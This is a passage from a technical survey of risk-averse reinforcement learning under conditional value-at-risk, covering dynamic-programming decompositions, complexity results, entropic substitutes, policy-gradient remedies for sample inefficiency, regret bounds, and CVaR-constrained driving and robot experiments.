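Pflug and Pichler's formula remains correct because it concerns a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues suspect that the error went unnoticed for so long because the recursion does work for evaluating a policy. The cost-augmented method also remains valid, because in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula the planner minimises over both the budget and the policy, and the order of two minimisations doesn't affect the result.

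By the same reasoning, a risk-level recursion is valid for VaR. To keep the cost at or below some value in all but a fraction α of runs, the planner can divide α among the possible next states as an allowance for overruns. Overruns from each state must then stay within that state's share. The planner chooses both the shares and the actions to lower the VaR, so no adversary's choice comes between them.

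In the two-state example with α = 0.2, the planner gives the whole allowance to s₁. Since half of the runs pass through s₁, the level there is 0.4, which equals the probability that a₁ costs 150. The VaR is 90 with a₁ and 100 with a₂, so the planner takes a₁. This is correct for VaR, which would still be 90 if the 150 were larger.

Ni and Lai proposed a similar decomposition for entropic value at risk (EVaR), but Hau and colleagues show that, unlike the CVaR decomposition, it fails even for a fixed policy. For a fair coin toss with a loss of 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and α = 0.75, the EVaR is about 0.86, but the proposed formula gives 0.67, which is the CVaR. Hau and colleagues' corrected formula evaluates a fixed policy properly, but a planner can't use it to optimise, for the same reason as with CVaR.

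### How hard is the problem itself?

In complexity theory, a problem's difficulty is measured by how the running time of the best possible algorithm grows with the size of the input, so one method's failure does not show that a problem is hard. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which is an open question.

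How hard it is to compute an optimal policy for a risk objective depends mainly on how the cost of a run is defined. All results below assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities.

| Cost or reward of a run | Objective | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over a fixed number of steps | A mean of at least λ with a variance of at most v | NP-hard |
| A single value, set by the target state reached | CVaR | Polynomial; NP-complete with several kinds of value |
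| Average per step in the long run | CVaR | Polynomial; NP-hard with several kinds of value |
| Sum of non-negative whole numbers until a goal is reached | CVaR | Exact algorithms that take exponential time |
| Sum of whole numbers of either sign | CVaR | At least as hard as the Positivity problem |

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove their mean-variance result using the puzzle of dividing numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 can be split into 7 + 8 and 4 + 5 + 6. They build a decision problem in which half of the runs end at once with a total reward of zero. The other half pass through one state for each number, where the agent either gains or loses that amount. The variance is zero only if each of these runs also totals zero, so an algorithm that could find a zero-variance policy whenever one exists could solve the puzzle, which is NP-hard in general.

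This proof does not apply to CVaR. It relies on variance penalising unexpectedly good totals, which forces the agent to reach a total of exactly zero. An agent that minimises CVaR would take the gain every time.

When the numbers are small, Mannor and Tsitsiklis can solve some versions of the problem exactly in pseudopolynomial time by including the accumulated reward in the state. For the version in the table, they offer only an approximation. If the policy can depend only on the time and the current state, the problem is NP-hard even when all the numbers are small, so it has no pseudopolynomial algorithm unless P = NP. Removing the agent's memory to simplify it can therefore make planning harder.

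CVaR is easy to optimise when rewards don't accumulate over a run. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) studies runs whose value depends only on which target state they reach first. A planner can describe a policy by how often it uses each action and how likely it is to end in each target. The VaR must be one of the targets' values, so the planner tries each value in turn and solves a linear programme for it. This takes polynomial time, even with additional limits on the mean and on VaR.

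They extend this to the long-run average cost per step. Almost every run eventually stays in one part of the decision problem, so the only lasting uncertainty is which part. This objective differs from the long-run CVaR of Wang and colleagues, which measures the tail of the costs of individual steps.

The problem is NP-hard when there are several kinds of cost, such as delay and damage, even if the policy only has to satisfy CVaR limits. This is because choosing randomly between two actions can give a higher CVaR than either action alone. Suppose one action always costs 5 and another costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.2 both have a CVaR of 5, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives 6.25. To meet a limit of 5, the agent must therefore choose one action with certainty. With enough such limits, a planning problem can encode a logic puzzle made up of yes-or-no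 choices.

The problem closest to ordinary reinforcement learning is minimizing the CVaR of the total cost an agent accumulates before reaching a goal. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives two exact algorithms for non-negative whole-number costs without discounting, one based on linear programming and the other on value iteration. Both take exponential time in the worst case.

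If every step costs 1, then CVaR = n + E/α, where n is the VaR and E is the expected number of steps remaining after step n, with finished runs counted as zero. Once the agent has passed step n, the run is certainly in the tail, so the agent should minimise the mean from there. This is the same effect that made the agent gamble after an early loss. The planner therefore needs to track the accumulated cost only up to the VaR.

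The VaR can be very large even in a small problem. An agent that must toss ten heads in a row, starting again after each tail, needs only about ten states. But it takes 2,046 tosses on average, and at α = 0.05 the VaR is about 6,100 tosses. Each additional head required roughly doubles both the average and the VaR.

Meggendorfer also shows that the best policy may need exponential memory. In his example, batches of runs keep arriving at a choice between a safe action and a riskier one with a slightly lower average cost. The choice makes no difference for early batches, which finish well before the VaR, and for late ones the agent should take the riskier action. The agent should take the safe action only for the batch that straddles the VaR, and to recognise that batch it has to count an exponential number of steps. Meggendorfer also gives an example in which minimising the VaR first and the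 rest of the tail afterwards picks the wrong action.

### Costs of either sign

The argument about passing the VaR fails if some steps reduce the accumulated cost, because a cost that has passed the VaR may later fall back below it. Piribauer and Baier proved in 2020 that optimising the CVaR of such a cost is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, an old question in number theory.

The Positivity problem is to decide whether every term of a linear recurrence sequence is positive. In such a sequence, each term is a fixed linear combination of the few terms before it. For example, starting with 1, 1 and repeatedly taking twice the last term minus three times the one before gives 1, 1, −1, −5, −7, 1, 23 and so on. If some term is not positive, a computer will eventually find it by listing the terms. If all of them are positive, the listing never ends, and nobody has a general method for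 deciding when to stop. These recurrences matter for planning because the advantage of one action over another, as a function of the cost accumulated so far, can follow one. Finding the best policy may then require knowing the sign of every term.

The Positivity problem was still open in late 2026. In *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) discuss the related Skolem problem of deciding whether a linear recurrence sequence contains a zero. Nobody knows a general algorithm for it, and known methods don't even cover all sequences in which each term depends on the previous five. An algorithm for Positivity would also solve the Skolem problem, because the squares of a sequence's terms form another linear recurrence sequence, whose terms are all positive exactly when the original has no zero. In *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences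 via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions*, Hagihara (2026) reports that nobody knows whether Positivity is decidable for a wider class of sequences either, where the coefficients may change from term to term.

Luca and colleagues show that the Skolem problem is decidable if a strengthened version of Cramér's conjecture about gaps between prime numbers holds. All zeros of the relevant sequences would then occur before position exp(exp(10H log H)), where H is roughly the largest number in the sequence's definition. For H = 12, this position has about 10¹²⁹ digits, so checking every term up to it would be impractical.

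The result on CVaR concerns exact answers for undiscounted sums. With discounting, a planner can ignore everything beyond a certain step with only a small error, as with the worst-case objective. This makes the problem finite, though it may still be large.

### Entropic substitutes

One alternative is the exponential objective, which needs no extra state. Minimising it is the same as minimising the mean of exp(λC). Let M(s) be the lowest mean of exp(λC) that a policy can reach from state s. Without discounting, it satisfies

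M(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(λ c(s, a, s′)) · M(s′).

The costs incurred so far multiply the term for every possible future by the same factor, so they can't change which action is best. In the two-step run, the agent takes the certain cost of 20 if λ is above about 0.015 and gambles if it is below, whatever the first step cost. The simpler recursion therefore never finds the policy that gambles only after a loss, and the static CVaR at α = 0.6 is 100 or 103.3 instead of 95.

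With discounting, an agent using the exponential objective still doesn't need to remember its past costs, but it does need to know the time. Discounting multiplies a cost at step t by γᵗ, which has the same effect as replacing λ with λγᵗ. At γ = 0.95, the effective λ after 50 steps is less than 8 per cent of its original value. The agent becomes almost risk-neutral late in the run, which would be odd for a vehicle that can crash at any time. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik showed in 2024 that, for undiscounted total cost, a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, provided that every policy eventually ends the run.

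The objective, the mean of exp(λC), can also be infinite. If each step adds 1 to the total cost C and the run ends with probability 0.1 after every step, the mean is finite only for λ below about 0.105. Larger values of λ, which express more caution, give every such policy the same infinite score.

The entropic approach also works in games where two players take turns on a graph with random moves. Baier, Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and Piribauer proved in 2023 that both players have optimal policies that need neither memory nor randomness.

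EVaR is closer to CVaR because the designer sets α rather than λ. A planner can optimise it by solving the exponential problem for many values of λ, adding log(1/α)/λ to each result, and keeping the lowest sum. As with the search over budgets, this is valid because the planner minimises over both λ and the policy. In the two-state example at α = 0.5, the EVaR is about 131 for a₁ and 100 for a₂, so the planner correctly takes a₂.

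Since EVaR is never lower than CVaR, a policy with an EVaR of at most 100 also has a CVaR of at most 100. But the bound can be loose. For route B at α = 0.05, the EVaR is 156 and the CVaR is 88, so a designer who used EVaR to enforce a CVaR limit of 100 would reject route B even though it meets the limit.

### Worst-case hardness and real problems

NP-hardness means that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, unless P = NP. It doesn't show that exponential time is necessary, or that the instances engineers meet are hard. The proofs rely on decision problems built to encode another hard problem, using numbers that must cancel exactly. An engineer who can tolerate a CVaR that is 1 per cent too high doesn't need to solve that encoded problem. Meggendorfer tested a prototype of his exponential-time algorithms and reports that risk-aware control is feasible on several moderately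 sized models.

Some safety problems also avoid this difficulty. If the only harm is a crash that ends the run, and all crashes are equally bad, a policy that minimises the crash probability also minimises the CVaR, and ordinary value iteration can find it. If crashes differ in severity but still end the run, the problem is one of reaching target states, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer's linear programmes solve it in polynomial time. The budget becomes necessary when many smaller losses add up, such as wear, delay or money spent.

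Checking a policy is also much easier than finding the best one. After using the risk-level recursion, a designer can hold the returned policy fixed and compute its true CVaR from the model or estimate it from simulated runs. In the two-state example, the recursion gives 96, but the true value would turn out to be 100 or 114, depending on which policy was returned. This check doesn't show whether a better policy exists, but if the requirement is a CVaR of at most 105, the designer can still accept the policy that scores 100 and reject the one that scores 114.

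## Learning a CVaR policy from samples

The planning methods so far assume known transition probabilities. A learner without them has to learn from episodes, which are complete runs of its own policy. The usual approach for CVaR is the policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and gives the probability π_θ(a | s) of each action a in each state s. After each batch of episodes, the learner changes θ slightly in the direction that lowers the estimated objective.

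### The CVaR gradient

For the mean cost, the gradient is

∇E[C] = E[C · G], where G = ∇log π_θ(a₀ | s₀) + ∇log π_θ(a₁ | s₁) + …

G is the direction in which to change θ to make the episode's actions more likely. An episode's probability is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the learner can compute G without knowing the transition probabilities.

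The gradient for CVaR follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which minimises z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α over the budget z. At the minimum, a tiny change in z has no first-order effect, so z can stay fixed at the VaR while θ changes. What remains is the mean of a modified cost, so the ordinary gradient applies:

∇CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) · E[max(C − z, 0) · G].

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, start from the same formula. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, reach an equivalent result for rewards by differentiating the tail average directly. Their estimate takes four steps:

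1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort them by cost and use the cost of the αN-th worst as the threshold z.
3. Discard all episodes that cost less than z.
4. Multiply each remaining episode's G by its excess over z, add the results and divide by αN.

Subtracting the threshold is essential. In the gradient for the mean, subtracting a constant from C changes nothing on average because G averages to zero over all episodes, but G need not average to zero over the worst ones. If every cost rose by 1,000, the best policy would stay the same, yet an estimate without the subtraction could change completely. Tamar and colleagues show that the error of such an estimate can be arbitrarily large.

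Suppose a driver currently takes each of the two original roads half the time, with α = 0.05. A batch of 100 trips contains two or three jams on average. The five worst trips are usually those jams plus a few trips on A, so the threshold is 10. The trips on A have no excess, so they contribute nothing. The jams have an excess of 50 or 190, so the driver learns to take B less often.

The gradient estimate points in the right direction, but its size varies a lot between batches. If θ is the log-odds of taking B, the true gradient is 19.5. A batch with two jams that cost 60 gives an estimate of 10, and one more jam that costs 200 raises it to 29. About 8 per cent of batches contain no jams and give an estimate of zero.

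Tamar and colleagues prove that their method converges to a local optimum, assuming that costs are continuous and that batches grow over time, though possibly very slowly. Chow and Ghavamzadeh instead adjust the threshold gradually, raising it when more than a fraction α of episodes exceed it and lowering it otherwise. The threshold has to change faster than the policy to stay close to the current VaR. They use the gradient to minimise the mean cost subject to a limit on CVaR. They also give versions that update after every step and include the remaining budget in the state.

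Tamar and colleagues tested their method on Tetris, where clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points respectively. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, the method achieved a better CVaR but a lower average score. Their policy depended only on the current state, although the best policy for static CVaR generally depends on the budget too.

### High variance and blindness to success

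With 100 episodes and α = 0.05, only the five episodes with the lowest returns contribute to the update. If contributions vary equally, an average over five is about 4.5 times as noisy as one over 100. A learner would need 2,000 episodes to get 100 from the tail. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a loss of sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α.

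They identify a second problem, which they call blindness to success. The discarded episodes are the good ones, and the learner gets no training signal from them, even when they went well because the agent acted well rather than because it was lucky.

One example is a maze with a target worth 16 points. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path goes through a zone where, in one episode out of five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the best average return, but the long path around the zone has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

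The agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient did not learn to take the long path. It sometimes took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those were among the worst 5 per cent. In most updates, the worst episodes were all ones in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target, losing exactly 32 points each time. The threshold was then also 32, so every excess over it was zero and the policy stopped changing.

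Better estimation would not fix this, because the objective itself is flat. If 25 per cent of episodes share the same worst cost, a small change in the policy leaves the worst 5 per cent exactly as they were. The learner can move only if a batch happens to contain so few of these episodes that the estimated threshold falls below their cost. Greenberg and colleagues prove that when a fraction β of episodes shares the worst cost, with β above α, the probability of this happening within n updates is at most

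n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches, the usual way to reduce gradient noise, make this problem worse because they lower the bound further.

### Sampling hard conditions more often

Greenberg and colleagues propose a two-part method called CeSoR, which tries to separate bad luck from bad decisions. The first part starts training at α = 1, so that all episodes count, and lowers α to its target over the first 80 per cent of training. After each batch, the second part checks which training conditions came with the worst results and makes them more frequent in the next batch.

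Importance weights correct for the changed frequencies. If the guard appears in 80 per cent of training episodes instead of 20 per cent, each episode with a guard gets a weight of 1/4 and each one without a guard gets a weight of 4. A fifth of every batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the agent's weak points change as it learns. If the sampler could draw episodes exactly from the tail, the variance of the gradient would fall by a factor of at least 1/α, which would cancel the original loss of sample efficiency, but in practice the reduction is smaller.

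In the maze, the agent needed both parts of CeSoR to learn the long path. Lowering α gradually without changing the conditions led it to the short path, and changing the conditions alone left it ignoring its successful episodes. In a driving game, the agent followed an erratic car that braked hard in about 4 per cent of episodes. At α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28 per cent lower than the alternatives'. The plain CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than a learner that minimised only the mean, which is less surprising given that the gradient used just four of the 400 episodes in each batch.

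Importance sampling also helped in Tetris, where Tamar and colleagues found that it more than doubled the speed of convergence at α = 0.01 with 200 games per update. The drawback is that someone must be able to control the conditions. A designer can make a simulated car brake more often, and a company testing real cars can send them out at rush hour, but neither can cause a traffic jam on route B.

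### Using the discarded episodes

Other remedies leave the conditions alone and try to learn from the good episodes. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that many tasks need caution only in some states. Their policy is

π(a | s) = w(s) · π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) · πⁿ(a | s).

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, which can learn from every stored episode. The CVaR gradient trains only π′ and the weight w(s), which sets how far the combined policy departs from πⁿ in each state. πⁿ also leads the agent to the goal early in training, so the worst episodes no longer all have the same return.

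The mixture learned the cautious path in a maze where the plain gradient failed, but the researchers had given it the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance. It also learned to avoid noisy regions in two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, where agents trained with the plain gradient barely left the starting point. In these tasks and in a lunar-landing task, the risky option added random rewards with a mean of zero, so a policy could avoid it without losing average reward.

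In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) made the landing task harder by adding an average bonus of 70 for landing on the noisy side. The mixture's two parts favored opposite actions near the ground, and the mixture then converged to the risk-neutral policy.

**Return capping** keeps every episode but caps the returns of good ones. In terms of cost, it replaces each episode's total C with max(C, z), where z is a floor, and minimises the mean. Mead and colleagues prove that any policy that minimises this mean is also optimal for CVaR, provided that z is the VaR of the best CVaR policy. In the two-route example, the best CVaR policy is to take A, so the floor should be A's VaR, which is 10. Clear trips on B then count as 10 instead of 5, which raises B's average to 13.9, and the driver takes A. With a floor of 5, B's average is still 9.15 and the driver takes B.

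Capping is close to the plain gradient, since max(C, z) is z plus the excess of C over z. If the floor z were the current policy's VaR and the learner used only whole-episode costs, with z subtracted, the two gradients would be the same up to a constant factor. Capping's advantage comes from two differences. First, the floor is meant to approximate the best policy's VaR, so while the agent is still bad, far more than a fraction α of its episodes exceed it. Second, the capped cost can be divided among the steps of an episode, making it easier to tell which actions were responsible.

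In a version of the guarded maze with continuous positions and no limit on the step penalty, Mead and colleagues trained each method six times at α = 0.05:

| Method | Cautious path | Short path | Did not reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR version of PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In a second maze, with discrete cells, the CVaR version of PPO also found the cautious path every time, but return capping needed about half as many steps.

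The floor is hard to choose because nobody knows the best policy's VaR in advance. Mead and colleagues let it follow the current policy's VaR but keep it below a limit, since a floor above every cost would make all episodes look alike. The CVaR of any known policy is a valid limit, and that of a policy that does nothing is often good enough. In both mazes, the theorem's recommended limit gave the worst results, because the agent settled on the short path before it discovered the long one. A higher floor made the two paths look equally good at first, so the agent explored both. In the landing task, the limit from the do-nothing policy did not work consistently, so they had to train a risk-neutral policy first, which took 400,000 additional steps.

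**Quantile gradients** use the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to α. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) minimises a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. Since the two are equal, the weighting changes how the learner estimates the objective but not the objective itself. The average helps because VaR has a valid recursion from step to step, so every transition, including those from good episodes, can improve the estimates.

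The learner estimates VaR by quantile regression. To find the cost that 5 per cent of runs exceed, it raises its estimate by 0.95 times a small step size when a run costs more than the estimate, and lowers it by 0.05 times the step size when a run costs less. These changes cancel out on average when 5 per cent of runs cost more than the estimate.

Luo and Delage compared their method with return capping, mixtures and the plain gradient. They trained each method ten times, using batches of only 20 episodes. In the maze, only their method quickly settled on the cautious path, and return capping did not find it in every run. In the landing task, only their method ended up landing on the quiet side almost every time. In a pole-balancing task, the plain gradient was also cautious but learned slowly.

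The maze result may be unfair to return capping. Luo and Delage note that return capping requires the VaR of the best CVaR policy, which is available in their maze, but this setting had worked worst in the earlier maze experiments. Their own method also lacks a full convergence proof. They train a policy that ignores the budget, and it is not known whether the VaR updates for such a policy converge from an arbitrary start.

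**Reward redistribution** goes back to Bäuerle and Ott's recursion, which keeps the budget in the state but charges the excess only when the run ends. This gives the learner little to go on in a long run. In an endless discounted run it is worse, because a table filled with zeros satisfies the recursion, so a learner that starts from zeros never changes them. Muni and colleagues instead charge each step for the amount by which it increases the overrun:

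max(c − z, 0) − max(−z, 0),

where z is the budget before the step and c is the step's cost. In the two-step run with a budget of 20, an early loss of 100 incurs a charge of 80 immediately instead of at the end. The discounted charges still add up to the run's excess, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting budget, so the best policy is the same. Value iteration now converges to the right answer from any bounded starting table.

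This also allows a form of Q-learning in which each observed transition can update the estimates for every budget on the grid, because the cost of a step determines the next budget. In a small gridworld with craters, Muni and colleagues used 5,000 budgets and obtained policies for all values of α from one training run. These policies performed about as well as those computed from the true probabilities, except near α = 0.5 to 0.6, where the best route changes. They have tested the method only with tables, not neural networks.

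None of these ways of using good episodes produces more observations of a rare disaster. One clear trip on B can update 5,000 budgets, but it still provides only one observation for estimating how often jams occur. With return capping, clear trips on B and trips on A both count as 10, so the difference between the roads still comes entirely from the jams. These methods help most when the agent's own mistakes cause most of the worst returns, as in the maze.

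### Learning the whole distribution of cost

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the cost still to come, not just its mean. Write Z(s, a) for the random discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation between distributions:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as c + γZ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the random next state and a′ is the policy's next action. A common method stores a set of quantiles for each state and action and updates them by quantile regression after every transition. The learner can then read the CVaR of any action directly from the stored quantiles.

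Several algorithms built a policy by always taking the action whose remaining cost has the lowest CVaR. As Luo and colleagues recount, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that this rule need not converge to the best policy for either static or nested CVaR.

In the earlier two-step run, an agent following the rule always gambles, which doesn't give the best static CVaR. The rule doesn't minimise nested CVaR either. In the earlier route example, the agent chooses the two-stage version of route B over a road that always costs 100, although B's nested CVaR is higher. In both cases, the error comes from how the agent uses the learned distributions, which can be perfectly accurate.

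In Lim and Malik's correction, the agent tracks its budget z and chooses the action with the smallest expected excess, E[max(Z(s, a) − z, 0)]. It updates the budget as in Bäuerle and Ott's method. With a starting budget of 20, this gives the best policy in the two-step run.

If there is a unique optimal CVaR policy, the corrected update leaves it unchanged, but Luo and colleagues say that how the update behaves away from that policy is generally unknown. Neither the original rule nor the corrected one learned a reasonable policy in their landing task at α = 0.1, and neither generally worked well in their three robot tasks. The robot tasks required continuous actions, which Lim and Malik had not considered, so adapting the rules to continuous actions may partly explain the poor results there.

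### How much data caution requires

Experiments like these compare how fast methods learn on a few tasks, while regret bounds show how much data any method needs. Regret is defined as for Worst Path RL, with CVaR in place of the worst-case cost, and K is the number of episodes. The bounds below apply to problems with finite sets of states and actions, not to neural networks trained by policy gradients.

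A cautious policy takes more data to learn because its objective depends most on rare events. To estimate the average cost of a jam on route B with a standard error of 5, a driver has to see about 125 jams, which takes about 2,500 trips. Estimating the mean cost of a trip on B with the same precision takes about 20 trips. Jams occur on only a twentieth of the trips, and their costs vary more than those of ordinary trips.

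Wang, Kallus and Sun proved regret bounds for static CVaR in 2023. With S states, A actions, K episodes and total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(SAK/α). Their algorithm matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors, if the returns satisfy a continuity condition. Without that condition, its bound is of the order of √(SAK)/α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first expression by about 4.5 and the second by 20. The number of episodes needed for a given average regret grows with the square of these factors, so it is 20 times as large under the first bound and 400 times as large under the second.

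Nested CVaR can be far more demanding. Du and colleagues give an algorithm that plans before each episode with its current estimates of the transition probabilities and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is proportional to 1/α, so the smaller α is, the more the agent explores. For episodes of H steps, its regret is at most of the order of

min{ 1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1)) } · (HS/α) · √(HAK),

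again up to logarithms. Here w is the probability of reaching the rarest reachable state: the smallest positive probability, over all policies and steps, of being in any given state at that step.

Suppose α = 0.05, H = 10 and the rarest state appears in one episode out of 10,000. The first term in the braces is 100 and the second is about 716,000, so the first one applies. Multiplied by 1/α = 20, it makes the bound 2,000 times as large as at α = 1. Du and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows by a factor of 4 million.

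These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may do much better on a particular problem. But Du and colleagues also prove that some problems are this sensitive to rare states. In their construction, the agent can move down a chain of states, with a small probability of taking each further step, and its only important decision comes at the end. If there are five steps, each with probability 0.1, the agent reaches that decision once in 100,000 episodes. At α = 0.05, nested CVaR treats each step as certain, so the policy's score depends almost entirely on a decision the agent hardly ever gets to practise. For such problems, the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to 1/(αw), which is 200,000 in the earlier example.

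Static CVaR gives such a rarely reached state much less weight. An event that occurs in one run out of 100,000 accounts for only 1 in 5,000 of the worst 5 per cent of runs, so a mistake in that state barely changes the score unless it causes an enormous loss. This is why the static bounds contain no term for the rarest state.

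## How policies trained for tail risk behave

Regret bounds of this kind cover problems small enough to represent in a table. The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments, almost all of them on benchmarks that simulate robots, cars and buildings, with costs that the designers chose. In many of these experiments, the agent maximises average reward, and CVaR is used only to limit a separate safety cost.

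### An objective or a limit

Suppose a driver records time and damage separately. Route A takes 10 minutes and never causes damage. Another road, E, takes 5 minutes, but one trip in a hundred causes damage of 100. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of E's damage is 0.01 × 100/0.05 = 20. A driver who adds the two together and minimises the CVaR of the sum gets 10 for A and 25 for E, and so takes A. A driver with a limit solves a different problem:

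maximise E[R] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ d.

R is the total reward (here, the minutes with a minus sign), C is the total safety cost and d is the limit. With d = 10, the driver may pick E at random on half the trips, which halves the chance of damage and lowers the CVaR of the damage to 10. The average trip then takes 7.5 minutes. Most constrained reinforcement learning limits the mean cost instead. E's mean damage is only 1, so a limit of 10 on the mean would allow E on every trip.

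With a limit on damage, the designer doesn't have to decide how many minutes a dent is worth. But an agent within the limit has no reason to reduce damage further, and it will usually cause as much as the limit allows if this earns more reward.

To enforce the limit, most methods give the safety cost a price κ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises E[R] − κ(CVaR_α(C) − d), and after each round of training the price changes:

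κ ← max(0, κ + η(CVaR_α(C) − d)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the tail cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. E saves 5 minutes and adds 20 to the CVaR, so the driver prefers it as long as κ is below 0.25. With η = 0.01 and κ = 0 at the start, the driver takes E for three rounds, each of which raises κ by 0.1. At 0.3 the driver switches to A, κ drops back to 0.2, and the driver returns to E. The two roads then alternate. Averaged over time this gives the right answer, half of the trips on E, but every round on E breaks the limit. Real implementations change the policy more gradually, which dampens the swings, but the price still rises only after the tail cost has exceeded the limit.

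Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, compare how tightly a limit on the mean cost and a limit on the estimated CVaR bound the true CVaR. If the mean cost is at most 25, the CVaR can be as high as 25/α, which is 500 at α = 0.05. A policy reaches this bound if it incurs a cost of 500 in 5 per cent of runs and nothing in the rest. How close a policy trained on the mean comes to the bound depends on the task. If the agent instead keeps its estimated CVaR at or below 25, the true CVaR is at most 25 + δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the learned cost quantiles. This is about 29.5 for δ = 1 at the same α.

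### Driving in unfamiliar traffic

In an early test of CVaR as an objective for neural networks, *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) trained a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic and to merge onto a highway. The car controlled only its acceleration. A collision scored −50, an unfinished manoeuvre scored 0, and a completed one scored higher the faster it was. The network received α as an input, so one trained policy could drive at any level of caution. At lower values of α, the car was more cautious and waited for wider gaps.

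They then tested the car in traffic it had not trained in, where the other cars were up to 15 metres per second faster, more frequent, or both. The table gives the lowest and highest rates over six such settings, with 100 trials in each. In the left turn, every trial without a collision was a success. Their method builds on DDPG, a standard method that maximises average return.

| Policy | Left turn: collisions | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
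|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.1 | 0% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| α = 0.3 | 0% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–3% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 15–26% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 6–20% | 1–5% | 95–99% |

Caution prevented collisions in the left turn, with no failed turns. The most cautious cars completed every merge in the original traffic but hardly ever merged after the traffic changed.

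This follows from the scores. Suppose a slow but successful merge is worth 20. A car that never merges scores 0, so merging is better only if the worst fraction α of attempts averages more than 0. The collision probability must therefore be below 29 per cent at α = 1, 8.6 per cent at α = 0.3 and 0.6 per cent at α = 0.02. In unfamiliar traffic, few gaps will look as safe as the last threshold requires. Tang and colleagues had first tried raising the collision penalty to 1,000 for a car trained to maximise its average score, and that car often didn't attempt the manoeuvre either.

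The comparison across levels probably overstates the benefit of caution. At α = 1 the car maximises the average return, just as DDPG does, yet in the original traffic it crashed in 15 per cent of turns and 8 per cent of merges, while DDPG had no collisions. Training one network for every level at once may have hurt its performance at α = 1, so DDPG is the fairer baseline. Compared with DDPG, caution clearly helped in the turn, but in the merge it prevented only a few collisions per hundred attempts and reduced the number of completed merges by much more. All these counts come from tests of the finished policy and exclude the 5,000 training episodes. Zero collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3 per cent.

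The dual form of CVaR predicts some robustness of this kind, but not against cars faster than any in training, because such cars had zero probability during training. Waiting for a wide gap happened to suit faster traffic in the left turn too, but in the merge it left the car waiting.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give another reason to expect robustness. They prove that when the transition probabilities change, the loss in average reward is at most

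2γ/(1 − γ) × (largest change in the probabilities) × (value of the best state − value of the worst state).

When changed physics puts the agent in the wrong state, the harm is small if no state is much worse than the others. CPPO therefore adds a CVaR limit to PPO to raise the values of the worst states. The limit applies to the reward, not to a safety cost. It requires the worst returns to average at least a floor that moves with the returns of recent episodes.

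CPPO earned a higher average reward than PPO on all five simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs per task. For example, it scored 3,145 against 2,726 on Hopper and 183 against 122 on Swimmer, though only the Swimmer difference exceeds two standard errors. When Ying and colleagues changed the robots' mass or added noise to their observations after training, the gains were again clearest on Hopper and Swimmer. The researchers did not count safety violations during or after training, so these results are evidence only of robust reward.

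In one comparison, two methods seemed robust to changes in physics because they had learned almost nothing and so had little reward to lose. One was Chow and Ghavamzadeh's CVaR gradient with a neural network, which scored 7 on the Ant task, where PPO scored 3,372.

### Limits on a separate safety cost

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) limits the CVaR of a safety cost. The method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored transitions and rewards some randomness in the policy. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the distribution of future cost, and the multiplier update uses the CVaR of that distribution.

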